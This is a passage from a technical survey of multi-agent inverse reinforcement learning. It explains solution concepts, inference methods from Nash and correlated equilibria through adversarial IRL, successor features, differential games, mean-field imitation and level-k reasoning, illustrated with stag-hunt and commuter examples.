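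The observer must also choose a solution concept, the general rule that the agents' joint play satisfies. The agents' actions can rule out some concepts. For example, if two drivers' choices at a junction match more often than independent choices could, given everything in the state, the drivers are not in a Nash equilibrium with independent policies. Lin and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that the observer must know the concept in advance because the agents' actions don't reveal it. But the same play often fits several concepts, and each leads to different rewards.

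The paper covers five concepts, which the table applies to two players who always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. As in the previous section, each player may receive a bonus whenever the other defects, but here its size $b$ is unknown. The true value is $b = 0$, and the game stops being a dilemma once $b$ reaches 2, because mutual defection then gives each player at least as much as mutual cooperation.

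| Concept | What the observer assumes | Values of $b$ that fit mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | The players maximise the sum of their payoffs | 3 or more |
| Coordination equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium that gives each player its highest possible payoff | 4 or more |
| Adversarial equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium in which no player loses if the other deviates | 4 or less |
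| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | The Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff | Any |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | The correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff | Any |

When two people are stuck in a dilemma, an observer who assumes either of the first two concepts must wrongly conclude from the record of their play that there is no dilemma.

### Methods that start from known policies

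Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues (2012) present an early method for nonzero-sum Markov games in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Non-Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. They assume that the agents play a Nash equilibrium in every state, and they infer rewards for one agent at a time. The observer fixes the other agents' policies and looks for rewards under which the remaining agent's policy beats its alternatives by a wide margin, much as Ng and Russell did for a single agent. According to Lin and colleagues, the method covers only games in which an agent's reward does not depend on the others' actions. This excludes both of the small games used here, unless the state records every agent's actions.

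Lin and colleagues extend the Bayesian approach to the cooperative strategy, the coordination equilibrium and the adversarial equilibrium. For each, they find linear conditions on the rewards that hold exactly when the observed policies are the unique solution of the assumed type. The observer again supplies policies, transition probabilities and a prior, and solves one convex problem. However, many games have no coordination or adversarial equilibrium.

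Nobody had linear conditions for a unique utilitarian equilibrium, so the other two concepts needed a different approach. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal may tell each agent what to do, as a traffic light does. No agent gains by ignoring its instruction $a_i$ in favour of another action $a_i'$:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} P(a_{-i} \mid a_i)\,\big(R_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - R_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big) \geq 0$$

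In a Markov game, long-run values replace the rewards in this condition. The observer solves a linear program for rewards that make the observed play a correlated equilibrium and bring its total value as close as possible to what full cooperation would achieve. The program also favours large rewards so that the solution does not shrink to zero. The utilitarian Nash version is similar. Both versions assume that the agents found the best equilibrium available. If two hunters with stag hunt payoffs both hunt hares, an observer who assumes the utilitarian Nash equilibrium cannot recover those payoffs, because under them that equilibrium is for both to hunt stag.

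Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, predict play without first identifying the reward, so they do not need to select an equilibrium. They measure an agent's regret, which is how much more reward it could have received by switching from one action to another. The observer assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and looks for a distribution over joint actions with no more regret than the observed agents had, whatever the true weights are. Many distributions may qualify, so the observer chooses the most random one.

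If the observed play has no regret, it is a correlated equilibrium, and so is the prediction. Correlated equilibria suit this approach because a mixture of two of them is always another. For example, two hunters who toss a coin to decide whether both hunt stag or both hunt hare are in correlated equilibrium, since neither gains by ignoring the coin. The set of candidates is therefore convex, and exactly one member is the most random. The method applies to single-round games, and an observer who extends it to many stages has to account for how actions at one stage change the game at the next.

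### Adversarial training

All of these methods need small, countable sets of states and actions. In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) used neural networks to recover rewards from recorded trajectories in larger games. They introduced a solution concept called the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In a single-round game, suppose that each agent holds a provisional action and repeatedly redraws it as a logit response to the others' provisional actions. The equilibrium is the long-run frequency of each combination of actions. Every action has some chance of being drawn, so the process reaches the same frequencies wherever it starts, and a single-round game has exactly one such equilibrium.

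In the stag hunt at $\lambda = 1$, the hunters then choose stag about 15% of the time, compared with 6% in the logit equilibrium. At $\lambda = 4$ they almost never choose it, whereas the game has three logit equilibria. The concept removes the need to select among equilibria because it specifies how the agents arrive at their play.

To estimate the rewards, the observer asks how probable each agent's action is given the actions the others took. In games with long horizons this probability is hard to compute, so Yu and colleagues trained a classifier for each agent to tell demonstrated behaviour from imitation. The classifier, called a discriminator, has the form

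$$D_i(s, a) = \frac{\exp f_i(s, a)}{\exp f_i(s, a) + q_i(a_i \mid s)}$$

Here $a$ is the joint action, $q_i$ is the imitator's current policy for agent $i$, and $D_i$ is the estimated probability that the behaviour came from the demonstrations. The learned function $f_i = g_i(s,a) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s)$ adds a shaping term to the reward estimate $g_i$, so that $h_i$ can account for the shaping and $g_i$ can represent the reward alone.

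Training repeats three steps. The current imitators play the game and produce new trajectories. Each discriminator then learns to distinguish these trajectories from the demonstrations. Finally, a multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithm improves each imitator, using $\log D_i - \log(1 - D_i)$, which equals $f_i - \log q_i$, as its reward. When the discriminators can no longer do better than guessing, the observer keeps $g_i$ as the recovered reward and $q_i$ as the imitation policy.

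The concept has a weakness when the agents actually move at the same time. Suppose two hunters at $\lambda = 4$ independently choose stag 97% of the time, as in one of the logit equilibria. Each hunter is then as likely to choose stag when the partner chooses hare as when the partner chooses stag. The best-fitting $f_i$ therefore makes stag better than hare by about 0.87 in both cases, as if a hunter could bring down a stag alone. The data determine only how much better stag is on average across the partner's actions, and this method fills in the rest by assuming that the partner's action makes no difference. The error may be smaller in a game with many stages, because the state often shows where the others are heading.

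Adversarial training was an advance in 2019, but it needs a simulator in which the imitators can play. Zhang and colleagues also note that repeated policy optimisation can be unstable and take a lot of computation.

### Learning values without an adversary

Later methods avoid the discriminator by learning long-run values directly. An action's long-run value minus the discounted value of what comes next equals the reward for that action, averaged over what the others do. An observer can therefore look for values that make the recorded actions probable, then calculate the reward from them. *Multi-agent inverse Q-learning from demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called multi-agent marginal Q-learning. Because the method averages over the others' actions, each agent needs a value only for each of its own actions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the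 method assumes discrete actions, recovers explicit rewards through a separate fitting step, and in its reported form still collects extra play from the learned policies.

Zhang and colleagues designed MA-UITD to work from a fixed set of recordings, with no simulator and no knowledge of the dynamics. It assumes that agent $i$'s reward depends on the state it arrives in and has the form $r_i(s') = \Phi(s') \cdot w_i$. All agents share the learned features $\Phi$, and each has its own weights $w_i$. The central quantity is the belief-conditioned successor feature,

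$$\bar{\Psi}_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_{i,0} = a_i\right)$$

where the expectation uses agent $i$'s belief about how the others will act. In words, $\bar{\Psi}_i$ is the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes $a_i$ now and then follows its policy. Multiplying by $w_i$ gives the long-run value $\bar{Q}_i$. The agent's expectations about the others thus enter through $\bar{\Psi}_i$, and its preferences through $w_i$.

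Training alternates between two steps. In one, the algorithm adjusts $\bar{\Psi}_i$ and $w_i$ to give the action each agent took a higher value than its alternatives. For continuous actions it can't compare against every alternative, so it uses a sample of the agent's actions from elsewhere in the recordings. In the other step, the algorithm makes the successor features consistent over time by moving $\bar{\Psi}_i(s_t, a_{i,t})$ towards

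$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) + \gamma\,\bar{\Psi}_i(s_{t+1}, a_{i,t+1})$$

Each recorded next state reflects what the other agents did, so averaging over the recordings also averages over their behaviour. The algorithm therefore needs no separate model of the other agents. It outputs a reward function for each agent.

The observer assumes a logit equilibrium by assuming that agents make logit choices and that each agent's beliefs match the others' observed behaviour. The observer identifies which equilibrium it is from the recordings, so never has to solve the game or select an equilibrium.

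### What the simulations found

Zhang and colleagues compared the three learning methods in a nonzero-sum task called Gems. Each of two agents can collect its own gem for a reward of 1, or the two can collect a purple gem together for 6. Half of the demonstrations were fully cooperative and half fully competitive. The figures below are means over three training runs with discrete actions. The last column gives the correlation between the recovered reward and the true one on recordings not used in training.

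| | Mean return per agent | Purple share of gems collected | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 3.58 | 50% | – |
| MA-UITD | 2.95 | 45% | 0.71 |
| Marginal Q-learning | 2.59 | 51% | 0.14 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.52 | 0% | 0.23 |

Adversarial IRL recovered only the competitive half of the demonstrations and never collected a purple gem. The ranking of marginal Q-learning and MA-UITD by return is less certain, because the standard deviation of marginal Q-learning's return across runs was 0.54, larger than the difference between the two methods' returns. Marginal Q-learning's average share of purple gems was closer to the demonstrators' than MA-UITD's was, but MA-UITD was much more consistent from run to run.

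The methods differ more clearly in the rewards they recover. Marginal Q-learning imitated a fair amount of the behaviour, but its reward barely correlated with the true one. Part of the gap may come from using correlation as the measure, since adding a shaping term can lower it without changing play. MA-UITD excludes ordinary shaping terms by letting the reward depend only on the arrival state, which suits the true rewards in these tasks.

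Adversarial IRL did better in Simple Spread, a cooperative task in which two agents cover two landmarks. Its return was −22.1, compared with −21.6 for the experts, −21.8 for MA-UITD and −28.1 for marginal Q-learning. In Simple Push, where one agent tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to keep it away, MA-UITD came closest to the experts in both roles, and adversarial IRL was furthest from them.

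MA-UITD was the only method Zhang and colleagues tested with continuous actions. They report that its policies matched the expert in Gems, returning 3.98 compared with 3.34 for the demonstrators. But the demonstrators cooperated only half the time, so the higher return may mean that the policies cooperated more often than the demonstrators did. In Simple Push, the learned adversary returned −2.29, compared with −0.06 for the expert. Recovered rewards correlated with true rewards at 0.34 for the adversary and 0.72 for its opponent.

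The mixed demonstrations in Gems also don't quite match the method's assumptions, because the formal model has one stationary joint policy and this data came from two. Early in a cooperative episode, before the agents' positions show which kind of episode it is, the method assigns each agent a belief averaged over cooperative and competitive partners, though the demonstrators were presumably more certain about each other.

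### Continuous control

Engineers often model interaction as a differential game, in which time is continuous and each player chooses a control, such as a force or a steering angle. They usually write the players' objectives as costs to minimise, which are negative rewards. The standard tractable case is linear-quadratic, with linear dynamics and costs that are quadratic in the state and controls.

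Suppose two people are pushing a load back to its mark. The load's distance from the mark is $x$, and it moves at a speed equal to the sum of their pushes, $\dot{x} = u_1 + u_2$. Player $i$ minimises

$$J_i = \int_0^{\infty} \left(q\,x^2 + r\,u_i^2 + s\,u_j^2\right) dt$$

where $q$ is the weight on the load's distance, $r$ the weight on the player's own effort and $s$ the weight on the partner's. The observer sees that each player always pushes towards the mark with strength $x$.

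The inferred costs depend on the solution concept. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) covers three, all of which apply here. The values below assume $s = 0$. If the players cooperate to minimise the sum of their costs, the observed pushes imply $q = r$. They imply $q = 2r$ in an open-loop Nash equilibrium, where each player commits at the start to a schedule of pushes and takes the partner's schedule as fixed. They imply $q = 3r$ in a feedback Nash equilibrium, where each player responds to the load's position and expects the partner to do the same.

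A player who expects a partner to react has a reason to put in less effort, since the partner will push harder if the load stays away from its target. A player who expects this and still works as hard as one who doesn't must care more about the load. An observer who assumes the wrong solution concept can misestimate how much a player cares by a factor of three, even with perfect measurements.

Under the feedback concept, if $s$ is unknown, the observer learns only that $q + s = 3r$. The observed behavior is consistent with two selfish players with $q = 3$, $r = 1$ and $s = 0$, but also with a team whose players both have $q = 2$, $r = 1$ and $s = 1$, and so share the same cost. Because the partner's effort is always proportional to the load's distance, the observer cannot tell whether a player dislikes the distance or the partner's effort.

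Günther, Handwerker and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear—Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*, describe this whole set of solutions for games in which random disturbances grow with the state or with the players' own controls. Human movement has noise of this kind, and so do some financial models. The observer knows the dynamics and has recordings of a feedback Nash equilibrium. The first step is to estimate each player's control rule, $u_i = -K_i x$, by least squares. Substituting these rules into the equilibrium conditions leaves equations that are linear in each player's cost weights. Günther and colleagues collect them in a matrix $M_i$, so that the vector of cost weights $\theta_i$ fits exactly when

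$$M_i\,\theta_i = 0$$

and the weights have the required signs. Any solution for one player can go with any solution for another. There is no search over candidate costs and no repeated solving of the game.

The example has two players and a single state variable. Each player has three cost weights constrained by one equation, so the solutions form part of a plane. All one million pairs formed from 1,000 sampled solutions per player satisfied the equilibrium conditions to within rounding error. This confirms the algebra on simulated data but does not test the method on human movement.

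Noise that depends on the controls changes the inference. Each player's best control then depends directly on the others' controls, because pushes in the same direction add to the same disturbance. Suppose an observer of the example knew player 1's other two weights but used the equations for a noise-free game. The observer would estimate the weight on player 1's own effort as about 1.14 instead of the true 1, mistaking some of the player's caution about noise for a dislike of effort.

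A game with a given set of weights can also have several feedback equilibria. Günther and colleagues guarantee that the observed play is one of them, but someone who uses the recovered costs to predict play still has to work out which equilibrium the players will follow.

Another approach alternates between updating the costs and updating the control rules. *Inverse reinforcement learning control for linear multiplayer games* presents an algorithm that first evaluates the current rules, then changes the state weights in the costs to bring the rules closer to the expert's, and then computes improved rules for the new weights. A second version learns from data and does not require the dynamics or the expert's control rules.

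Driving and most other real tasks are not linear-quadratic. *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2021) handles such tasks by approximating the game as linear-quadratic near each demonstrated trajectory. Zhang and colleagues point out that this method requires known dynamics and a specified equilibrium model. The approximation is also local, so there is little reason to trust the recovered reward far from the demonstrated trajectories.

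### Learning the dynamics as well

*Game-theoretic inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao and Xie, 2022), reference 174 in Ruiz-Serra and Harré's review, presents a method for learning both the dynamics and the rewards of nonzero-sum multistage games. The method starts from demonstrated trajectories and a guess at the unknown parameters of the dynamics and of each player's cost. It assumes an open-loop Nash equilibrium, which must satisfy the equations of Pontryagin's maximum principle. Differentiating those equations shows how the predicted trajectory would change with each parameter, and the observer uses this to adjust the parameters so that the prediction moves closer to the demonstrations.

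The derivatives could take a lot of computation when there are several players. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the differentiated equations are the equilibrium equations of another game, which has quadratic costs and can be solved with explicit step-by-step formulas. Each update therefore involves an auxiliary game that is much easier to solve than the original. Unlike the logit and maximum-entropy methods, this method is deterministic, so it has no built-in model of players' mistakes. Cao and Xie demonstrated it in simulation.

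Learning the dynamics along with the rewards can add to the ambiguity. Suppose the observer of the two people with the load doesn't know how effective each person's push is. Their recorded pushes are always equal, so the observer can infer only their combined effectiveness from the load's movement. If each push counts for 1, an open-loop equilibrium with $s = 0$ gives $q = 2r$ for each player. But if the first player's push counted for 1.5 and the second's for 0.5, the load would move identically, and the observer would infer $q = 1.33r$ for the first player and $q = 4r$ for the second, because a player whose push has less effect must care more to push as hard as their partner.

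## Why are many agents harder than two?

Nearly all the games so far have had two players. With more players, the feasible reward set still splits into one problem per agent, but each problem gets bigger. Agents in a larger group can also form alliances, which the observer has to infer.

### Joint actions multiply

If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625. An unrestricted reward function assigns a number to every joint action in every state, so the number of values to infer grows just as fast. The evidence grows more slowly, because a five-action agent with logit responses supplies four equations per state, whether it has one partner or nine. Freihaut and Ramponi's sample bound for equilibria without randomisation is proportional to the number of joint actions, so going from two such agents to ten multiplies it by 390,625.

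Fortunately, few agents care about every detail of what nine others do. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) studies succinct games, in which a few parameters describe each player's payoffs. In a graphical game, for example, a player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours in a network. With five actions and two neighbours, each player has 125 payoffs, however large the network is. Congestion games need even fewer numbers. If ten drivers choose among five roads and care only about how many others are on their road, 50 numbers describe each driver's payoffs.

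These simplifications rely on assumptions about which agents affect one another. In a congestion game, drivers care only about how many others use each road, so the model can't represent a driver who avoids one particular neighbour. An observer who uses it anyway will wrongly attribute the avoidance to traffic.

### Nested models branch

When two agents model each other, each further step of "I think that you think that I think" adds one model. With $n$ agents, the models branch like a tree, because each agent models $n-1$ others, each of whom models $n-1$ others in turn. An agent therefore holds $(n-1)^k$ models at depth $k$. In a group of five, reasoning to depth three takes 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 models, compared with three for a pair.

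*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three agents, A, B and C. To reason two steps deep, A needs models of B and C. It also needs B's models of A and C, and C's models of A and B, which makes six models in all.

If everyone agrees on how a given agent behaves at each depth of reasoning, many branches of the tree are copies of one another. B's model of D is then the same as C's, and one calculation serves for both. This reduces the 84 models to 14, with four at the first depth (one for each other agent) and five at each of the next two (one for every agent). Standard level-k models make this assumption, which keeps them manageable.

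The saving disappears when agents hold different opinions of one another. Suppose B trusts D but C doesn't, and A knows this. A then needs two models of D, one for how B sees D and one for how C does. If each of the 84 models could take just two forms, trusting and suspicious, the observer would have to consider about $2 \times 10^{25}$ combinations for a single agent, compared with eight for an agent in a pair.

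### Equilibria are hard to find but easier to explain

Equilibrium models avoid the tree by assuming that everyone's beliefs are correct, but computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of them. A polynomial-time algorithm for Nash equilibria would give one for every problem in the class.

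Kuleshov and Schrijvers point out that this holds even for two players, but more players make the game larger and often add equilibria. One pair of stag hunters has three Nash equilibria, so five separate pairs together have $3^5 = 243$.

The hardness result also casts some doubt on the assumption that large groups play Nash equilibria, since the agents would have to find one too. Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest that Nash equilibrium may be a poor description of human behaviour for this reason. However, the result concerns the worst case, and people may reach equilibrium easily in the games they actually play. Correlated equilibria are a safer assumption in this respect, because simple learning rules lead to them. But there are more of them, and *Computational Rationalization* notes that a game can have infinitely many, with vastly different properties. For example, the stag hunters who toss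 a coin have one for every possible bias of the coin.

*Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) describes logit equilibria as equally hard to compute and concludes that inferring rewards from them is generally intractable. This objection is fair for methods that solve the game again for each candidate reward, but it doesn't apply when the observer already has the agents' policies, because checking an equilibrium is much easier than finding one.

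Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove this for single-round succinct games. As in Lin and colleagues' methods, known play makes the equilibrium conditions linear in the payoffs, but with many players each condition sums over millions of joint actions. In the road example, the observer can avoid this sum by computing the probability of each number of other drivers on each road, adding one driver at a time. This gives a linear program whose size grows only polynomially with the number of players and actions. Solving it either finds payoffs that explain the play or shows that none exist. The observer can also combine several games in one program, such as days on which different roads are closed.

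All this requires the observer to know the structure of the game. If the observer must also infer the network of a graphical game along with the payoffs, the problem becomes NP-hard, so it almost certainly has no polynomial-time algorithm. The observer can test any one choice of networks quickly. But each observed game may have several candidate networks, and the observer needs to find a combination under which a single set of payoffs explains every game.

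Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, extend the good news to Markov games. They set up a contest between one side that chooses the reward parameters $\theta$ and another that looks for profitable deviations from the observed policies $\pi^*$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\pi}\; \sum_i \Big( V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*; \theta) - V_i(\pi^*; \theta) \Big)$$

If the result is zero, no agent can gain by deviating, and $\theta$ explains the play. When the gains from deviating are convex in $\theta$, as they are for linear rewards, the values of $\theta$ that explain the play form a convex set, even if the game's equilibria don't. In the stag hunt, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, but the midpoint, where each hunter chooses at random, is not. But if two payoff tables each make hunting stag together an equilibrium, so does their average.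 An algorithm can therefore improve $\theta$ in small steps without getting stuck at one that is only locally best.

For Markov games, the guarantee requires complete equilibrium policies and a simulator that returns rewards, transition probabilities and their gradients. The number of steps is polynomial but grows as $1/\epsilon^{10}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the steps by 1,024. If the observer has only samples of play, it must find the equilibrium policies along with the rewards, which brings back the original hardness. In that case, Goktas and colleagues guarantee only a stationary point, which small changes cannot improve but which may still explain the play poorly.

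Their experiments also show that parameters can explain the observed play well without being the true ones. They simulated 500 markets of each of several kinds. In markets where buyers had linear utility, the algorithm recovered the buyers' budgets every time when only the budgets were unknown. When the buyers' tastes were unknown too, it recovered the true parameters in only 12% of markets, although the observed play was still close to equilibrium under the parameters it found. In markets with Cobb-Douglas utility, where each buyer spends a fixed share of its budget on each good, the equilibrium is unique and that figure was 99.6%.

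Goktas and colleagues also fitted a market game to hourly electricity prices in Spain. Its mean squared error was half that of ARIMA, a standard forecasting method. However, the final training and test periods they report both include 2018, so the comparison is not based purely on forecasts.

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inverse Game Theory*, argue that existing methods either cover only specific games or scale poorly with the number of players. They express the equilibrium as a variational inequality, a single condition on all the players' strategies at once, and infer the payoffs from it. Their framework has no built-in limit on the number of players. They report better results than earlier methods in tests on price competition, traffic routing and games in which players respond to a total.

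### Who is acting with whom?

To interpret an action, the observer has to know whose interests it served. This is harder with more agents because they can form more combinations of teams. Two agents can work together or separately, but three can divide into teams in five ways, five agents in 52 and ten in 115,975. In groups of three or more, some agents can also cooperate to compete against others, which a pair cannot do.

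Shum and colleagues infer teams by inverse planning. They build hypotheses from two kinds of plan: a best response, which serves only the agent making it, and a joint plan, in which a team acts as if one decision-maker controlled all its members and maximised the sum of their rewards. Once the observer has a plan for some agents, it can treat those agents as part of the environment and plan for the rest. In one hypothesis, B and C assume A is naive and plan jointly against it, and A best-responds to their plan.

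The algorithm weighs these hypotheses with the logit rule and Bayes' rule, as in other inverse planning. Shum and colleagues tested it on a stag hunt played on a grid, with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare was worth 1 point to whoever caught it. A stag was worth 20, split among the hunters who caught it. Stags moved away from hunters, and at least two hunters had to enter a stag's square at the same time to catch it. The game ended with the first catch. Thirty-seven people watched nine scenes a few moves at a time and used sliders to rate whether each pair of hunters was cooperating.

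The algorithm's answers were close to the participants' average ratings across all the team structures. Both could often identify the teams after a single move, and both revised their judgements when a hunter who had seemed to be helping with a stag went after a hare instead. People were generally more cautious than the algorithm, but in one scene they recognised a team sooner. Shum and colleagues suggest that people consider cooperation more likely from the start, whereas the algorithm gave every hypothesis the same prior probability. Averaging over the hypotheses matched people's ratings better than picking the most likely one.

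In a second experiment, participants predicted the hunters' next moves. The algorithm's predictions correlated with theirs at above 0.7, and it did better than a level-k model without joint plans. A level-k hunter responds only in its own interest, so the model cannot represent a team.

The experiments compared the algorithm with human judgement, so they don't show whether either was right about the teams. Catching a stag also requires hunters to converge on one spot, so a crude rule based on distance might do well in such scenes. Shum and colleagues plan tests in which such a rule wouldn't do well. They also say that their computations scale poorly with the number of agents.

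The algorithm also knew what each catch was worth. An observer who had to infer the rewards as well could explain B's help in two ways: B belongs to a team with C, or B is acting alone and values C's points. Here a larger pool of agents can help, because the observer can watch the same agent with different partners. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model agent $i$'s reward in a group of $n$ as

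$$R_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a_i) + \frac{c_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k(s, a_k)$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $c_i$ is its concern for others, which is negative if it wants to harm them. Within one group, the observer can determine own rewards only up to a shaping term. Different partners act differently and so change the transition probabilities the agent faces, and a shaping term that fits in one group may fail in another. If every agent appears in two groups that differ enough, the observer can recover own rewards up to a constant. One spare agent can be sufficient. With $n+1$ agents, three groups that each leave out a different agent put everyone in at least two.

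The model assumes that the agents know one another's own rewards and that each agent cares about everyone equally. The second assumption excludes most coalitions, because their members care more about each other than about outsiders.

### Treating the others as a crowd

For large groups, Shum and colleagues suggest that coarser methods that don't model individual minds may be necessary. Mean-field games are the main example. They describe the limit of a game with very many identical agents, in which no single agent affects the whole. Each agent responds only to the population's distribution $\rho_t$, the share of agents in each state at time $t$.

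If the sequence of distributions is fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. A policy $\pi$ is in equilibrium if it is a best response to that sequence and the sequence is the one that results when everybody follows $\pi$. The second requirement is the consistency condition:

$$\rho_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s \rho_t(s) \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, \rho_t)$$

Suppose commuters choose between a main road worth $3 - 4x$, where $x$ is the share of commuters who take it, and a back road always worth 1. In equilibrium half of them take the main road, because both roads are then worth 1. If more took it, the main road would be worth less than the back road, and some would switch.

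*On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (Ramponi, He and colleagues, 2023) reviews the main inverse methods. The earliest treats the population as one decision-maker that maximises average reward. This works for cooperative populations but gives biased reward estimates for others. An observer who used this method and knew everything about the commuters except the crowding penalty would estimate the penalty as 2 instead of 4. If the commuters were maximising their average reward, only a quarter of them would take the main road. Half of them take it, so the observer would conclude that they mind crowding less than they do.

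Later methods assume an equilibrium. Mean-field IRL estimates the population's distribution from the data, holds it fixed, and looks for a reward that makes the observed policy a best response by a wide margin. Two others use adversarial training. One adds a bonus for randomness, and the other handles correlated equilibria, such as those that arise when drivers follow public route recommendations. Both also hold the population fixed, which reduces the problem to single-agent inference.

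Holding the population fixed hides how an agent's reward depends on what the others do. Suppose the true reward for taking the main road is $3 - 4x$, where $x$ is the share of commuters who take it. While half of them do, an observer can't tell this reward from a constant reward of 1. If roadworks then reduce the value of the back road to 0, the true reward implies that three quarters of commuters will take the main road, but the constant one implies that all of them will.

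Ramponi and colleagues study imitation without recovering rewards. They measure the mean-field version of the Nash gap, which is how much one agent could gain by deviating if the whole population adopted the learned policy. The table shows how their upper bounds on this gap grow with the number of steps $H$, for a given imitation error.

| What the imitator matches | Only rewards depend on the population | Dynamics depend on it too |
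|---|---|---|
| The experts' action probabilities | $H^2$ | Exponential |
| How often the experts take each action in each state, with the population held at the experts' distribution | $H$ | Exponential |
| The same frequencies, with the population following the learned policy | $H$ | $H^2$ |

If only rewards depend on the population, the bounds are much like those for a single agent. If transitions also depend on it, the first two bounds contain the factor $(1 + L_P)^H$, where $L_P$ measures how strong that dependence is and $H$ is the number of steps. At $L_P = 0.1$, this factor is 6.7 over 20 steps and about 13,800 over 100.

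Their test game shows why errors can grow so quickly. Everyone starts in a good state and can move to a bad one, which nobody can leave. One action leads straight to the bad state. The other is safe at first but becomes riskier as more of the population ends up there. The experts always take the second action. Suppose an imitator takes the first action 1% of the time, and the risk of the second equals the share of the population in the bad state. A lone imitator among experts has about a 10% chance of being in the bad state after ten steps. If everyone is such an imitator, practically the whole population is there by then.

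The exponential results are upper bounds with no matching lower bounds, so the true difficulty may be lower. In simulations of this game, matching frequencies while the population followed the learned policy consistently worked best. However, Ramponi and colleagues left a practical algorithm for later work. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) studies imitation when random shocks affect the whole population at once.

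The mean-field approach avoids the explosion of joint actions and nested models by treating individuals as interchangeable, which removes much of what agents ordinarily know about each other. It cannot represent a partner who copies the agent's last move, because no single agent's move affects anyone else. It also cannot represent coalitions, leaders with followers, or differences in taste. For example, if half the commuters love the main road and half hate it, the observer sees the same even split that indifferent commuters would produce, and concludes that the typical commuter is indifferent.

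A group of twenty is difficult for both approaches because it has too many agents to list every possible team, yet each agent is still 5% of the group and may well influence the others. The 2026 simulations by Zhang and colleagues and by Günther and colleagues had only two agents each, so they don't show how well those methods would work with twenty.

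## How can an observer infer how deeply an agent reasons about others?

Equilibrium and level-k models assume different beliefs about the other agents, so an observer infers different rewards depending on the model. The observer has to either assume how deeply the agent reasons or infer it together with the reward.

### Three models of limited reasoning

Nagel proposed the level-k model in 1995 to explain how people play a guessing game. Each player picks a number between 0 and 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, such as two thirds. Level-0 players pick at random, so their average is about 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33. A level-2 player picks 22, expecting everyone else to pick 33, and so on. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, but Lin notes in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*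 (2022) that almost nobody does.

In general, a level-$k$ agent gives a best response to others who are all level $k-1$:

$$\pi_i^k \in \arg\max_{\pi_i} V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^{k-1})$$

The usual level-0 policy is to choose uniformly at random. It mainly serves as a starting point for level-1 beliefs, and many researchers assume that few or no people play that way.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer and colleagues introduced in *A cognitive hierarchy model of games* (2004), an agent responds to a mixture of all the levels below its own. If $f(j)$ is the share of the population at level $j$, a level-$k$ agent believes that another agent is at level $j < k$ with probability

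$$\mu^k(j) = \frac{f(j)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}$$

The agent is right about the relative numbers of lower-level players, but wrongly believes that no one else reasons at its level or higher. Camerer and colleagues recommend a Poisson distribution for $f$, which describes the population with a single number, the mean level $\tau$. At $\tau = 1.5$, a level-2 agent believes that 40% of the others are level 0 and 60% are level 1.

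Stahl and Wilson's quantal level-k model replaces the best response with a logit response, $\pi_i^k(a_i \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\lambda\, \bar{Q}_i^k(s, a_i)\big)$, where $\bar{Q}_i^k$ is the long-run value of an action, averaged over what level $k-1$ agents would do. In the original version, the precision $\lambda$ can differ between levels, and a level-2 agent can be wrong about the precision of level-1 agents.

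Unlike agents in a logit equilibrium, quantal level-k agents can be wrong about each other. When two level-2 agents meet, each assumes the other is level 1. However, once the observer has fixed the level-0 policy, $\lambda$ and the agent's level, a quantal level-k agent has only one possible policy in a single-round game, so the observer doesn't have to select an equilibrium. In the stag hunt with a stag worth 4 and $\lambda = 1$, agents at levels 1, 2 and 3 hunt stag about 27%, 13% and 8% of the time, approaching the 6% of the logit equilibrium.

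### One hunter, several stag values

Now suppose the observer knows that a hare is worth 3 and that $\lambda = 1$, but not what a successful stag hunt is worth to the hunter. Call that value $v$. Over many rounds the hunter chooses hare 73.1% of the time, so the log-odds of hare over stag are 1. If the hunter believes that the partner will choose stag with probability $p$, then hunting stag is worth $pv$, and

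$$3 - pv = 1, \qquad v = \frac{2}{p}$$

A level-1 hunter thinks the partner chooses at random, so $p = 0.5$ and $v = 4$. A level-2 hunter thinks the partner is a level-1 hunter with the same payoffs, who would choose stag with probability $1/(1 + e^{3 - v/2})$. Here $p$ depends on $v$, and solving the two equations together gives $v \approx 5.11$. In a logit equilibrium where both hunters behave alike, $p$ must equal the observed 26.9%, so $v \approx 7.44$.

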